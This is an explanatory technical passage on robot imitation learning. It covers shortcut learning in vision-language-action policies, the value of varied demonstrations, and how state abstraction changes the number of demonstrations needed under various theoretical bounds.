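Adding the third object worked best, although the demonstrations of moving each original object still came from only one camera. If the third object was the target in half of each camera's recordings, the viewpoint would still carry half a bit of information about which object to move. The policy seems to have learned from the third object that the viewpoint doesn't matter, and applied this to the other two. Some of the gain may come from having more demonstrations, since the comparison didn't keep their number fixed.

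The generated images are a form of data augmentation, which alters existing recordings instead of collecting new ones. Xing and colleagues also tried swapping objects between scenes. Software cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted in an object from the other part of the dataset. This lowered π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. They used a simplified version of the method and measured only the shortcut, not how often the robot completed the task.

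However, the same data mislead some networks more than others. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO test with two tasks and a large difference in viewpoint. π0 succeeded on 70% of the familiar combinations and none of the swapped ones, where it attempted the wrong task 99% of the time. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never attempted the wrong task, though it completed the right one only 10% of the time. With an older version of its language-and-vision component, SmolVLA took the shortcut in 45% of trials. The demonstrations were identical, so fixing the data is only one way to prevent shortcuts.

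Gerigk and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a classifier trained to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and trains those features to make the classifier fail. The visual evidence for the task keeps changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more reliable indicator of the task. Success on the swapped combinations rose from 0% to 48% for π0, from 10% to 73% for SmolVLA, and from 0% to 28% for π0.5, the successor to π0. In one of the three π0.5 training runs, however, the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

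Scrubbing keeps the whole input, as the fourth view recommends, and the task could still be recovered from the visual features afterwards. But Gerigk and colleagues tested it on only two tasks at a time. They also chose its strength partly based on success on the swapped combinations, which a developer can do only after suspecting a particular shortcut.

Instructions can contain shortcuts too. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies in which the word "red" triggers a downward movement whatever the scene looks like. More varied kitchens wouldn't fix this, because the false link is between a word and a movement.

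### Hiding information from the expert

Demonstrations also depend on what the expert knows. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues hide part of the task from the expert but give the learner the full recorded images.

In a maze, a player who can see the whole layout walks straight to the goal. A clone of that player has to work out the route from the layout, and if it has few mazes to learn from, it may memorise them. A blindfolded player, who sees only the nearby squares, has to search, and the same way of searching works in many mazes. This player acts the same way in any two mazes that have looked the same so far, so an action-preserving abstraction φ of the game's history can merge more cases, even though the learner's input is unchanged.

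Their Theorem 3.1 bounds how far the clone falls short of the best policy for each task, averaged over tasks:

E[ J(π*_T) − J(π̂) ] ≲ R·H · ( ε_gen + ε_opt + √( I(T; Z) · |A| · log(|A|/δ) / m ) + log(|Π|·m/δ) / n ).

The sign ≲ means that the formula leaves out constants and smaller terms. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Its parts are as follows:

- **R·H** is the largest total reward multiplied by the number of steps, and is the price that the bound puts on mistakes.
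- **ε_gen** is the expert's own error, or how often the expert's action differs from the optimal one. A blindfold can increase it.
- **ε_opt** is the share of recorded steps that the clone still gets wrong after training.
- **The square root** covers the step from the demonstrated tasks to new ones. T is the task, Z is the expert's internal picture of the situation, and I(T; Z) is how much that picture reveals about the task. |A| is the number of actions and m the number of demonstrated tasks.
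- **The last term** is the error within the demonstrated tasks, which falls with n, the number of demonstrations per task, much as in the single-task bound of Foster and colleagues.

If a blindfold reduces I(T; Z) from 8 bits to 2, the square root halves. Halving it without the blindfold would take four times as many tasks. The last term stays the same, so more demonstrations of each task are no substitute for a blindfold.

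The trade has a downside unless ε_gen stays low. Zisselman and colleagues argue that ε_gen can be zero when the only reward is for reaching the goal, because a detour that reaches it is still optimal. They measured how much the experts explored but not I(T; Z), and a blindfolded player also learns more about a maze while searching it. The experiments therefore support the method more directly than they support the theorem.

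The first experiments used Maze and Heist, two games from the Procgen benchmark, which generates a new layout for every level. In Heist, the player also has to collect coloured keys to open locks. People played 200 training levels 20 times each, either seeing everything or, when "blindfolded", seeing only the area around their character. The clones had memory because searching well requires knowing where one has been. Both kinds of clone did well on the training levels, but those trained on the blindfolded experts did better on new levels.

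Searching takes longer, so blindfolded games also provide more data. A version of Maze with 100 training levels was run to check whether the extra data explained the difference.

| Expert | Games | Recorded steps | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole maze | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Sees the whole maze | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Doubling the ordinary data closed only a tenth of the gap, so the extra steps can't be the main reason.

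In the second experiment, a real robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole of the same shape. The experts steered it using images from cameras on its wrist. For the blindfold, software covered the hole in the live images, and the experts had to turn the peg until it fitted. In one set of tests, the experts instead saw images with random noise added to every pixel. The clones learned from demonstrations with a square and a star, 400 for each kind of blindfold. The demonstrations did not include the plus or the ellipse.

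| What the expert saw | Demonstrations that succeeded | Square | Star | Plus (unseen) | Ellipse (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole covered | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Covering the hole raised success on the unseen shapes from 20% and 17% to 100% and 96%. It also helped with the square and the star, probably because an expert who can't see the hole keeps correcting by feel, and those corrections make up for small errors in the robot's position.

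Under heavy noise, the experts themselves succeeded only 58% of the time and most of the benefit was gone, although they varied the peg's angle almost as much as with the hole covered. Exploration seems to help only if it usually ends in success. Zisselman and colleagues leave open how to find the right amount of blindfolding for each kind of task.

The peg results also lack the check on data quantity. For four of the five training shapes in the full experiment, blindfolded demonstrations were 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as ordinary ones.

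### How performance grows with variety

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, provided the best-known measurements of what varied scenes and objects are worth. People with hand-held grippers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations, and robots then carried out more than 15,000 trials. In two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, the shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law,

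1 − score = β · X^(−α),

where X is the number of training environments, objects, or pairs of the two, and β and α are fitted constants.

Adding demonstrations with the same environments and objects stopped raising scores after about 50 per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Using 32 pairs, Lin and colleagues reached success rates between 85% and 92.5% on four tasks, in eight new environments with new objects.

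On the mouse task, 32 pairs gave a score of 0.93, and the law Lin and colleagues fitted predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191. That is 37 times as many pairs to reduce the shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of about seven. The fit has only six points, and they did not test the prediction.

They recommend using a single new object in each environment. Each object then appears in only one place, which resembles the fragmentation in OXE. This does no harm here because the robot does the same task everywhere, so recognising the place doesn't help it predict what to do. A dataset with one *task* per environment would recreate the conditions of the ten-viewpoint experiment in which MiniVLA failed.

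One of their results suggests that varied demonstrations are not enough by themselves, and that the network also needs visual features learned from a huge number of other images. On the same water-pouring data, a pretrained image encoder scored 0.90 when training could adjust all its weights and 0.00 when its weights stayed fixed. An encoder that started from random weights scored 0.03. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on LIBERO in a milder form.

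Later work has extended the main finding to other settings. For robots that navigate outdoors and indoors, performance often depends on where the data were collected. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) tested policies in four countries and found that data from new places kept helping, while more data from the same places soon stopped helping. *π0.5* (2025) trained household robots on data from 3 to 104 locations. In unseen homes, the 104-location policy did about as well as one whose training data included those homes. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews this evidence, notes that the number of unique samples stayed the same as the number of locations grew, so the improvement came from variety. However, removing the other kinds of training data made π0.5 much worse, even when its training data included the test homes.

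Varying scenes or objects during training helps most with new examples of whichever was varied. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared the two directly, though it trained robots by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Adding scenes while keeping a single object improved success in unseen scenes by up to 36.5 percentage points, but performance on unseen objects at first fell below its starting level. With eight training tasks in each case, varying the scenes was 6.6 points better than varying the objects on unseen scenes, and 9.4 points worse on unseen objects.

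*Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), a study of simulated prosthetic hands, found that success with unseen objects rose from 26.84% to 42.22% as the number of training objects increased from 10 to 100, with most of the gain coming before 75. Varying rooms and objects together helped more than varying either alone. The hand still failed more than half the time, so it is far from usable.

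Variety in how experts behave helps less reliably. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a wider range of tasks helped more than additional demonstrations of each task, but that differences between experts, such as how fast they moved, could make learning harder. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that increasing variety in movement paths first helps imitation and then hurts it. A likely reason is that varying an irrelevant feature breaks its false link to the action, whereas varying the action in the same situation adds noise to what the learner must predict.

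*The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth and precision as largely separate, so a robot that can work in any kitchen may still be unable to fit a plug into a socket.

### What varied demonstrations cost

Critics object that varied data are too expensive to collect. Gerigk and colleagues give this as their reason for changing the training instead, and Xing and colleagues accept that building a large, balanced dataset from scratch is often unaffordable. Ten yes/no features produce 1,024 combinations, and a real room has far more than ten features.

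Supporters can reply that demonstrations don't have to cover every combination of features to break false links. Setting each irrelevant feature independently of the task is enough, for instance by tossing a coin before each recording. With 400 demonstrations, the correlation left by chance is typically about 1/√400, or 0.05, however many combinations there are. A bridge between two parts of a dataset can also be small, like the third object in the experiment with π0.

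The measurements of Lin and colleagues also support this reply. Since 50 demonstrations per place were enough, collectors could spend their time moving to new places, and four people gathered the data for two new tasks in one afternoon. But these were short, single tasks. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take 500 such afternoons, and Lin and colleagues did not study generalisation across tasks because of the amount of data it would take.

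Collectors can also choose more carefully which factors to vary. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) starts with demonstrations that vary one factor at a time, such as lighting or table texture. It estimates how much performance would improve with more variation in each factor, then allocates a fixed number of new demonstrations to the factors with the largest expected gain.

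Some variety can come from cheaper sources. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a policy trained on robot recordings together with ordinary images and text, which generalised much better than a version trained on robot recordings alone. Image generation is cheaper still, but Xing and colleagues warn that it can introduce visual errors, and they have not tried it on a dataset as large as OXE.

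It is hard to say which of these methods is the most cost-effective. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) finds that controlled studies of scaling in robot learning remain rare, and calls for experiments that vary the amount and diversity of data independently. Collectors can also combine varied demonstrations with an abstraction from one of the other views. For example, *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) marks the target objects with boxes and measures how generalisation grows with the number of object types.

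Recording demonstrations in more places doesn't remove every false correlation. A lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes does so in every city. Hiding it from the driver during the recordings would change nothing, because the driver never looked at it. Someone would have to disconnect the lamp or switch it on at random, and they would first have to suspect that it was misleading the learner.

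## How many demonstrations does abstraction save?

Demonstrations are expensive to record, so it helps if a learner needs fewer of them. In theory, the right abstraction can cut the number needed a hundredfold or more for a learner that would otherwise treat every state separately. The saving is probably much smaller for a neural network, which already treats similar states alike.

### Counting states

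*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a bound for learners that handle each state separately. If the expert is deterministic and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the average shortfall of behavioural cloning after n demonstrations of H steps is

J(π_E) − E[J(π̂)] ≲ |S| · H² / n,

where |S| is the number of states and ≲ leaves out a constant. The paper also constructs problems on which no learner can do better, even one that can ask the expert what to do as it acts.

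The proof of the upper bound shows when the number of abstract states can replace |S|:

1. At each time step, the learner copies the expert in every state that some demonstration visited at that step, so it makes no mistakes there.
2. If the expert visits a state with probability p, all n demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the average error rate, which is never more than about 0.37/n. Adding this up over all the states gives at most 0.37 · |S|/n.
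3. A learner that errs at rate ε on the expert's states loses at most H²ε in total reward.

The learner can also copy the expert by abstract state. If the expert takes the same action in all the states that φ merges, one visit to an abstract state shows the right action for all of them. The paper doesn't discuss abstraction, but its proof still applies, because the calculation for unvisited states works for any grouping and the loss of H²ε depends only on how often the learner errs. This gives a bound of |S_φ| · H² / n for any φ that preserves the expert's actions, even if φ doesn't preserve rewards or dynamics. Going from the driver's 1,024 states to four abstract states makes the bound 256 times smaller.

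This argument also requires choosing φ without using the same demonstrations. Otherwise, a learner could put every recorded braking state in one group and all other states in another. That φ has only two abstract states and fits the record perfectly, but it is no use for deciding whether to brake in states the driver never visited.

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better on long runs. The paper's MIMIC-MD algorithm splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in the states that appear in the first half. For the remaining states, it chooses the policy whose visits best match those in the second half. This lowers the bound to |S| · H^(3/2) / n.

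The finer abstraction of the second view may therefore require fewer demonstrations than its size suggests. With H = 100, the bound for plain cloning on four abstract states is 4 × 100²/n = 40,000/n. If φ also preserves the dynamics and so needs 32 abstract states, the bound for MIMIC-MD is 32 × 100^(3/2)/n = 32,000/n. The comparison is rough because the bounds leave out constants. MIMIC-MD also needs accurate transition probabilities, and its optimisation problem can be very hard to solve for long runs.

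A learner needs more demonstrations if they don't include the expert's actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* calculates that the FAIL algorithm of Sun and colleagues, which learns from observations alone, has a shortfall of about √(|S| · |A| · H⁵ / n) when it considers every deterministic policy. The number of demonstrations needed still grows in proportion to the number of states, so an abstraction can reduce it by the same factor. But making the shortfall ten times smaller takes 100 times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times as many for cloning.

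### Counting policies

A learner that has to find φ from the demonstrations needs a different kind of bound. The bound by Foster and colleagues, 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, applies here because it depends on the number of candidate policies instead of the number of states. The learner can consider many abstractions at once, as long as Π includes every policy that each of them allows.

The expert must still be deterministic and, most importantly, its policy must be in Π. The learner must also act in the same environment as the expert.

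The horizon does not appear in the bound because the proof compares whole runs. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they take the same actions and visit the same states. The probability that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is acting. A disagreement reduces the total reward by at most R, the largest total reward in a run, so the learner's expected loss is at most R times that probability.

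In the driving example, suppose a run scores 1 if it has no accident and 0 otherwise, so R = 1. The table shows how many demonstrations are enough, according to the bound, to keep the shortfall to at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

| Features the learner's rule may use | Candidate policies | Natural logarithm | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light and the pedestrian | 16 | 2.8 | 517 |
| Any two of the ten features | 45 × 16 = 720 | 6.6 | 822 |
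| Any three of the ten features | 120 × 256 = 30,720 | 10.3 | 1,122 |
| Any two of a thousand features | 499,500 × 16 ≈ 8 million | 15.9 | 1,567 |
| All ten features | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 710 | 57,078 |

Under these assumptions, a learner that has to find the right pair of features needs 305 more demonstrations than one that is told the pair, while a learner that uses no abstraction needs over 56,000 more. Searching adds so few because the number added depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs. Even with a thousand features to choose from, the learner needs only about three times as many demonstrations as if it knew the pair. Without an abstraction, each extra yes/no feature doubles the logarithm of the number of policies.

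The numbers can be much higher than a learner needs. Given the right pair, it could learn the driver's rule from a single run, if that run included all four combinations of light and pedestrian.

An expert who sometimes acts at random is harder to copy. For such an expert, Foster and colleagues' bound includes a term proportional to √(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. When this term dominates, cutting the shortfall tenfold takes about 100 times as many demonstrations. Abstraction still helps by making Π smaller, but it doesn't change the square-root dependence on n. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with three states, two actions and only two candidate policies in which the shortfall still shrinks this slowly.

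### Why the real saving may be smaller

Finding φ took few extra demonstrations in the driving example because the learner already had a list that included the right features. A camera image comes with no such list. No two pixels reliably show whether a traffic light is red, so the learner can't just choose two pixels out of a million, even though that choice would also take few extra demonstrations by this count. It has to search through possible image encoders, which vastly outnumber pairs of features. Methods from the third view can avoid much of this search when they supply a good list of objects or keypoints.

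The demonstrations also have to make wrong features fit worse than right ones. Suppose one of the driver's ten features is whether the car ahead is braking, and in every recording this matches the traffic light exactly. A rule based on the car ahead and the pedestrian fits as well as the driver's own rule, however many such recordings there are. The bound still holds, because both rules work equally well on roads where the match continues. But the bound gives no guarantee for an empty road, where the learner could run a red light.

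If the two features differ on 1% of steps, it takes about 300 independent steps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference, and about 3,000 if they differ on 0.1%. Consecutive steps in a drive are not independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

The comparison with 57,078 demonstrations also exaggerates the benefit for most learners, because it assumes a learner that treats every state separately. Foster and colleagues also analyse policies that combine features linearly, for which the shortfall is about R · d / n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights. The driver's rule fits this form, because the learner can add up the evidence for braking and compare it with a threshold. The learner needs 11 weights to use all ten features and three to use only the right two, so the right abstraction reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of about four.

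A neural network is harder to analyse, but the number of demonstrations it needs probably depends on the complexity of the rule it has to learn, not on the number of possible states. Foster and colleagues found support for this when they trained networks to close sequences of brackets in the correct order, which requires a more complex rule as the sequences get longer. The imitators fell further short of the expert on longer sequences, and the weights in the expert's network, whose size is a rough measure of its rule's complexity, also grew. In a car-racing game, both the weights and the shortfall grew much less as the task got longer.

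An abstraction therefore saves a network many demonstrations only if it makes the rule much simpler to learn. Replacing a cluttered image with the positions of a few objects might do that. Dropping the state of the radio from a list of ten features probably wouldn't, because a network can learn to give it a small weight.

The best way to measure the saving is to train the same network with different abstractions and plot success against the number of demonstrations. If one abstraction reaches 80% success with 50 demonstrations and another needs 200, the first saves 150 demonstrations. Much of the evidence doesn't come from such comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared different numbers of visual tokens at only one dataset size, so their results don't show how many extra demonstrations would have had the same effect. Cobo and colleagues mostly reduced the amount of practice with a reward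 rather than the number of demonstrations, and Peng and colleagues' feature lists changed the training scenes as well as the masks.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared different levels of detail, although its agents learned from rewards instead of demonstrations. It built abstract states from expected outcomes, and a setting k from 1 to 4 controlled how many outcomes they included. The agents then learned reusable skills on these states. All four versions learned faster than an agent without such skills. Performance was best throughout training with k = 3 and got worse when k was raised to 4. An abstraction can therefore slow learning if it is too detailed or too coarse, but the experiment doesn't show how large either effect would be for agents that learn from demonstrations.

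### Sharing an abstraction between tasks

If finding φ takes many demonstrations, a learner can draw them from several tasks. *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that has demonstrations of many tasks with the same states and actions. Its φ turns each state into a vector, and a separate linear policy for each task turns the vector into action probabilities. For every candidate φ, the learner fits the best linear policy for each task. It then keeps the φ with the lowest average loss and uses it unchanged on new tasks.

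Let Φ be the set of candidate abstractions, B the largest length of a vector that φ can produce, and ε the acceptable shortfall. Leaving out constants and the dependence on the confidence level, the requirements are:

- **Number of earlier tasks:** H⁴B² · log|Φ| / ε².
- **Demonstrations of each task, including the new one:** H⁴B² · |A| / ε².
- **Demonstrations of the new task when learning it from scratch:** H⁴B² · max(log|Φ|, |A|) / ε².

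Sharing φ therefore greatly reduces the number of demonstrations a new task needs if log|Φ| is much larger than the number of actions. The driver has two actions and chooses two of ten features, so log|Φ| = log 45 ≈ 3.8, and sharing at best roughly halves the number of demonstrations. The set of possible image encoders is far larger, so the potential saving is much greater. Arora and colleagues caution that this comparison is only qualitative because it is between upper bounds.

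The earlier tasks used to learn φ also require demonstrations. Ignoring constants, the number of earlier tasks needed equals the number of demonstrations needed to learn one new task from scratch. Suppose that number is 1,000, and that a new task takes only 50 demonstrations once φ is known. Learning φ then takes 1,000 earlier tasks with 50 demonstrations each, or 50,000 in total, and each new task saves 950. If nobody needed the earlier tasks for their own sake, sharing φ reduces the total number of demonstrations from the 53rd new task onward. If the earlier demonstrations have already been recorded, it saves demonstrations from the first new task.

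The guarantee assumes that experts are deterministic, that a single φ works well for all of their tasks, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. It covers only average performance across new tasks. If none of the earlier drivers reacted to wet roads, φ may omit whether the road is wet. No number of demonstrations from a new driver who slows down on wet roads can correct this, because the learner no longer changes φ.

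Arora and colleagues' experiments show both the benefit and this kind of limit. They trained φ on demonstrations from up to 16 experts, then compared cloning on top of it with learning a new task from scratch. On a combination lock with irrelevant features added, learning φ from even one expert helped. On a simulated swimmer that had to move at a given velocity, φ learned from only two or four experts helped with few demonstrations of the new task, but learning from scratch did better once there were enough of them, so an imperfect φ can save demonstrations at first and still limit performance later. Adjusting φ on the new task might avoid the limit, but Arora and colleagues leave that for future work.

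More demonstrations of the same tasks can't fully replace a wider range of tasks, as the bound in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* also implies.

### What abstraction does not cure

The driver in the example has only two actions, but a real brake pedal can take any position. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors in copying continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the environment is smooth and tends to settle down by itself. Using a smaller set of states does not solve this problem.

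The bounds for discrete actions rely on the learner usually choosing exactly the same action as the expert. With a continuous pedal, it almost never will. If the expert presses the pedal 41.2% of the way and the learner presses it 41.3%, the actions differ, although the difference may not matter. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a smooth function that the learner observes without noise at n points. The learner can learn the function with an average error of about 1/n, but in the worst case it still almost never predicts the exact value. Rounding the pedal position to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also grow exponentially.

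Their main theorem concerns learners whose policies are smooth and either deterministic or add the same random noise in every state. For some problems, the error on the expert's states falls as n^(−s/k), while the error when the learner acts is at least about

1.05^H · n^(−s/k),

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for a run of 100 steps and 17,000 for one of 200. It applies to any method that learns only from expert data, including methods that also know the reward.

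Abstraction can still save many demonstrations here. The usual error rate for learning a function of k variables with s derivatives from n exact examples is n^(−s/k). With s = 2 and constants ignored, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 100 million examples with eight variables, but only 100 if an abstraction removes six irrelevant ones. Over 100 steps, however, the factor of 130 could turn an error of 0.01 into 1.3, if the ceiling is that high. Reducing that to 0.01 would take about 13,000 examples, even with two variables.

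The errors grow because the learner doesn't know how the environment responds. The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own environment stable, but the same behaviour would make the other unstable. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which environment the learner is in, and removing irrelevant features doesn't supply it. A learner that knew the dynamics could consider only policies that keep the environment stable. Other recordings of the same environment, which supporters of the second view use to learn φ, might therefore help with this problem when a smaller φ does not.

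Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid the growth without learning the dynamics. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. Another is a diffusion policy, which can vary its randomness from state to state. Ordinary cloning can also work if the expert's demonstrations cover nearby states widely enough, because the learner then has examples to follow after a small mistake.

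When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult problems, the errors of plain cloning grew quickly. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it chose four or eight actions at a time. Doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy because this environment returns to rest by itself. They also prove that in unstable environments, no method that uses only expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

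Many continuous tasks may be easier than this. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its shortfall didn't grow when they lengthened the task.

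## How much of the expert's behaviour is lost?

A learner that copies an expert through a state abstraction φ can make two kinds of error. Approximation error occurs when φ merges states in which the expert acts differently, because no abstract policy can then match the expert, however many demonstrations there are. Estimation error occurs when there are too few demonstrations to show what the expert does in every abstract state, so the learner has to guess in some of them. Making φ coarser usually increases approximation error and reduces estimation error.

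### How the two errors trade off

In the driving example, suppose the light is red on 30% of steps and a pedestrian is in the road on 2%, independently of the light. The six extra features, such as the radio, are each on or off at random, and the driver ignores them. In each abstract state, the learner takes the action it has seen most often there. If it has never seen the state, it chooses to go. The table shows how often its action would differ from the driver's, on average, if all recorded steps were independent.

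| φ keeps | 20 recorded steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| The light and the pedestrian | 1.6% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| The light, the pedestrian and six extra features | 28.8% | 20.5% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

With 20 steps, the learner given only the light does slightly better than the one given the right features. The demonstrations probably don't include a pedestrian at a green light yet, so the extra feature doesn't help. It also makes "red light with a pedestrian" a separate state, which may not appear in the demonstrations. The learner given eight features needs more than 1,000 steps to overtake the one given only the light.

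*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a game of "hot and cold" on an endless grid. The agent never sees its position, only whether its last move took it closer to the goal or further away. Its abstract state is the last few moves and signals. Mustakim and Lehnert counted how often each action was optimal after each sequence of moves and signals, in games that started within three steps of the goal. The agent chose actions in proportion to these counts rather than learning by trial and error, so the method is close to cloning an optimal expert.

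The agent then started 50 steps from the goal and made the fewest mistakes when it remembered four steps. One or two steps gave it too little information about the direction of the goal. As its memory grew beyond four steps, it more often met sequences that were not in its table, and it acted at random when it did. The table already covered every sequence that could occur from the training positions within a fixed number of steps, so more training from those positions would not have helped. A fine abstraction can therefore fail in new situations even if the learner has no estimation error in the old ones.

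Their theory predicts a U-shaped curve, with the loss highest when there are very few or very many abstract states. One of its terms is (|S_φ| − 1)/(T + |S_φ| − 1), where T is the number of training steps. This term reflects how often the agent meets abstract states in the test that it never saw in training. With 1,000 training steps, it is 0.3% for four abstract states and 51% for 1,024. The theory also assumes that approximation error falls steadily as the number of abstract states grows, but whether it does depends on which distinctions φ adds. Adding the radio doubles the number of states without reducing the driver's approximation error.

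Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, give a similar split for reinforcement learners that explore through an abstraction. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward that one such learner loses per episode, averaged over K episodes, is at most

ε_rep + H · √(|S_φ| · |A| · H / K).

ε_rep measures how much the rewards and transitions of merged states differ, H is the number of steps in an episode, and |A| is the number of actions. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the second term but leaves ε_rep unchanged. The formula doesn't directly apply to an imitator, which learns from different data, but an imitator's abstraction error also stays the same with more data.

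### From wrong actions to lost reward

Knowing how often a copy's actions differ from the expert's isn't enough to tell how much reward it loses. Abel and colleagues relate the two in a lemma that they use to justify their compression objective. Let k be the average KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the copy's. The lemma states that

E[V^expert(s) − V^copy(s)] ≤ √(2k) · V_max,

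where V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total reward, R_max the largest reward for one step and γ the discount factor. The limit is a fixed share of V_max, however long the task is.

A simple chain is a counterexample to the lemma. The expert stays on a path and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The copy leaves the path with probability 0.01 at each step, after which it can never return or earn anything. The divergence is k = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 at every state on the path, so the lemma limits the loss to about 14% of V_max. The copy's value is 1/(1 − 0.99γ), which gives the losses in the table. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that count.

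| γ | Effective horizon | Limit from the lemma | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 14% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 14% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 14% | 99% |

At γ = 0.9999, the expert's value is 10,000 and the copy's is about 99, because the copy leaves the path after 100 steps on average. For any fixed chance of leaving, the loss approaches 100% as the horizon grows. A correct bound of this kind must therefore depend on the horizon or allow a loss of 100%.

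The mistake is in the proof in Abel and colleagues' supplement. The copy can lose value by choosing a different action now or, even if it chooses the same action, by making mistakes in later states. The proof multiplies both losses by the difference in action probabilities. In the chain, the copy stays on the path with probability 0.99 and then faces the same future loss as before, but the proof counts only 1% of that loss.

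A lemma in the supplement does include a horizon factor. It limits the difference between the states that two policies visit to Δγ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest total difference in their action probabilities at any state. But the next corollary loses the factor again by mixing up average and total reward. In the chain, Δ is 0.02, so the corollary would limit the loss to about 2% of V_max. The results in Four Rooms don't depend on these proofs, because Abel and colleagues measured each policy's value directly.

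Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove the standard bound. If the average divergence on the expert's states is at most ε, then

V^expert − V^copy ≤ 2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)².

They also give an example with three states in which the loss really does grow with the square of the effective horizon. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits a similar bound into two parts, for rewards between 0 and R_max:

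√(ε/2) · R_max · [ 1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)² ].

The part with 1/(1 − γ) is half the limit in the faulty lemma. The other part covers the losses from reaching different states, and at γ = 0.9999 it is 9,999 times as large. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) finds the same dependence on the horizon but measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from copy to expert. That version gives no finite limit for the chain, because the divergence is infinite when the copy sometimes takes actions the expert never takes.

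In long tasks, the correct bounds often guarantee nothing. For the chain, the tighter bound on the loss is 71% of V_max at γ = 0.9 and far more than 100% at the two higher values of γ. To lose only 1% at γ = 0.9999, the copy could leave the path at most about once in a million steps. A low cloning loss is therefore weak evidence that a copy will do well in a long task where it can't recover from mistakes.

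These results are consistent with the bound of Foster and colleagues, which doesn't include the horizon. Their bound applies if the learner can represent the expert's policy, in which case the learner's chance of leaving the path falls as it sees more demonstrations. An abstraction can stop that chance from falling. Suppose φ merges the path with junctions where the expert turns off, and the junctions make up 1% of the visits to the merged state. The learner then has a 1% chance of turning off at each step on the path, even with unlimited demonstrations.

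An imitator can reduce the effect of the horizon by also comparing the states it reaches with those the expert reaches. Xu and colleagues analyse generative adversarial imitation, which trains a second network to distinguish the two and rewards the imitator when that network mistakes its states for the expert's. If the remaining difference is small, the loss grows only in proportion to the effective horizon. In the chain, the comparison would show that the imitator spends 99% of its discounted time off the path. Unlike plain cloning, this method requires the imitator to act in the environment or a simulator.

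### How compression erases rare actions

A rare action can determine how a run ends. Suppose another expert driver intends to go in 70% of steps, brake in 29.9% and swerve around an obstacle in 0.1%. The expert takes the intended action with probability 0.98 and each of the other two with probability 0.01. The ideal abstraction for copying this driver has three abstract states, one for each intention.

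The objective of DIBS, the compression algorithm of Abel and colleagues, is the entropy H(S_φ) plus β times the average KL divergence from the expert. Merging the swerve state with the "go" state changes it as follows:

1. The entropy falls by 0.001 · ln(701) + 0.7 · ln(0.701/0.7) ≈ 0.00755.
2. The merged state's policy is the weighted average of the two, so it swerves with probability 0.0114.
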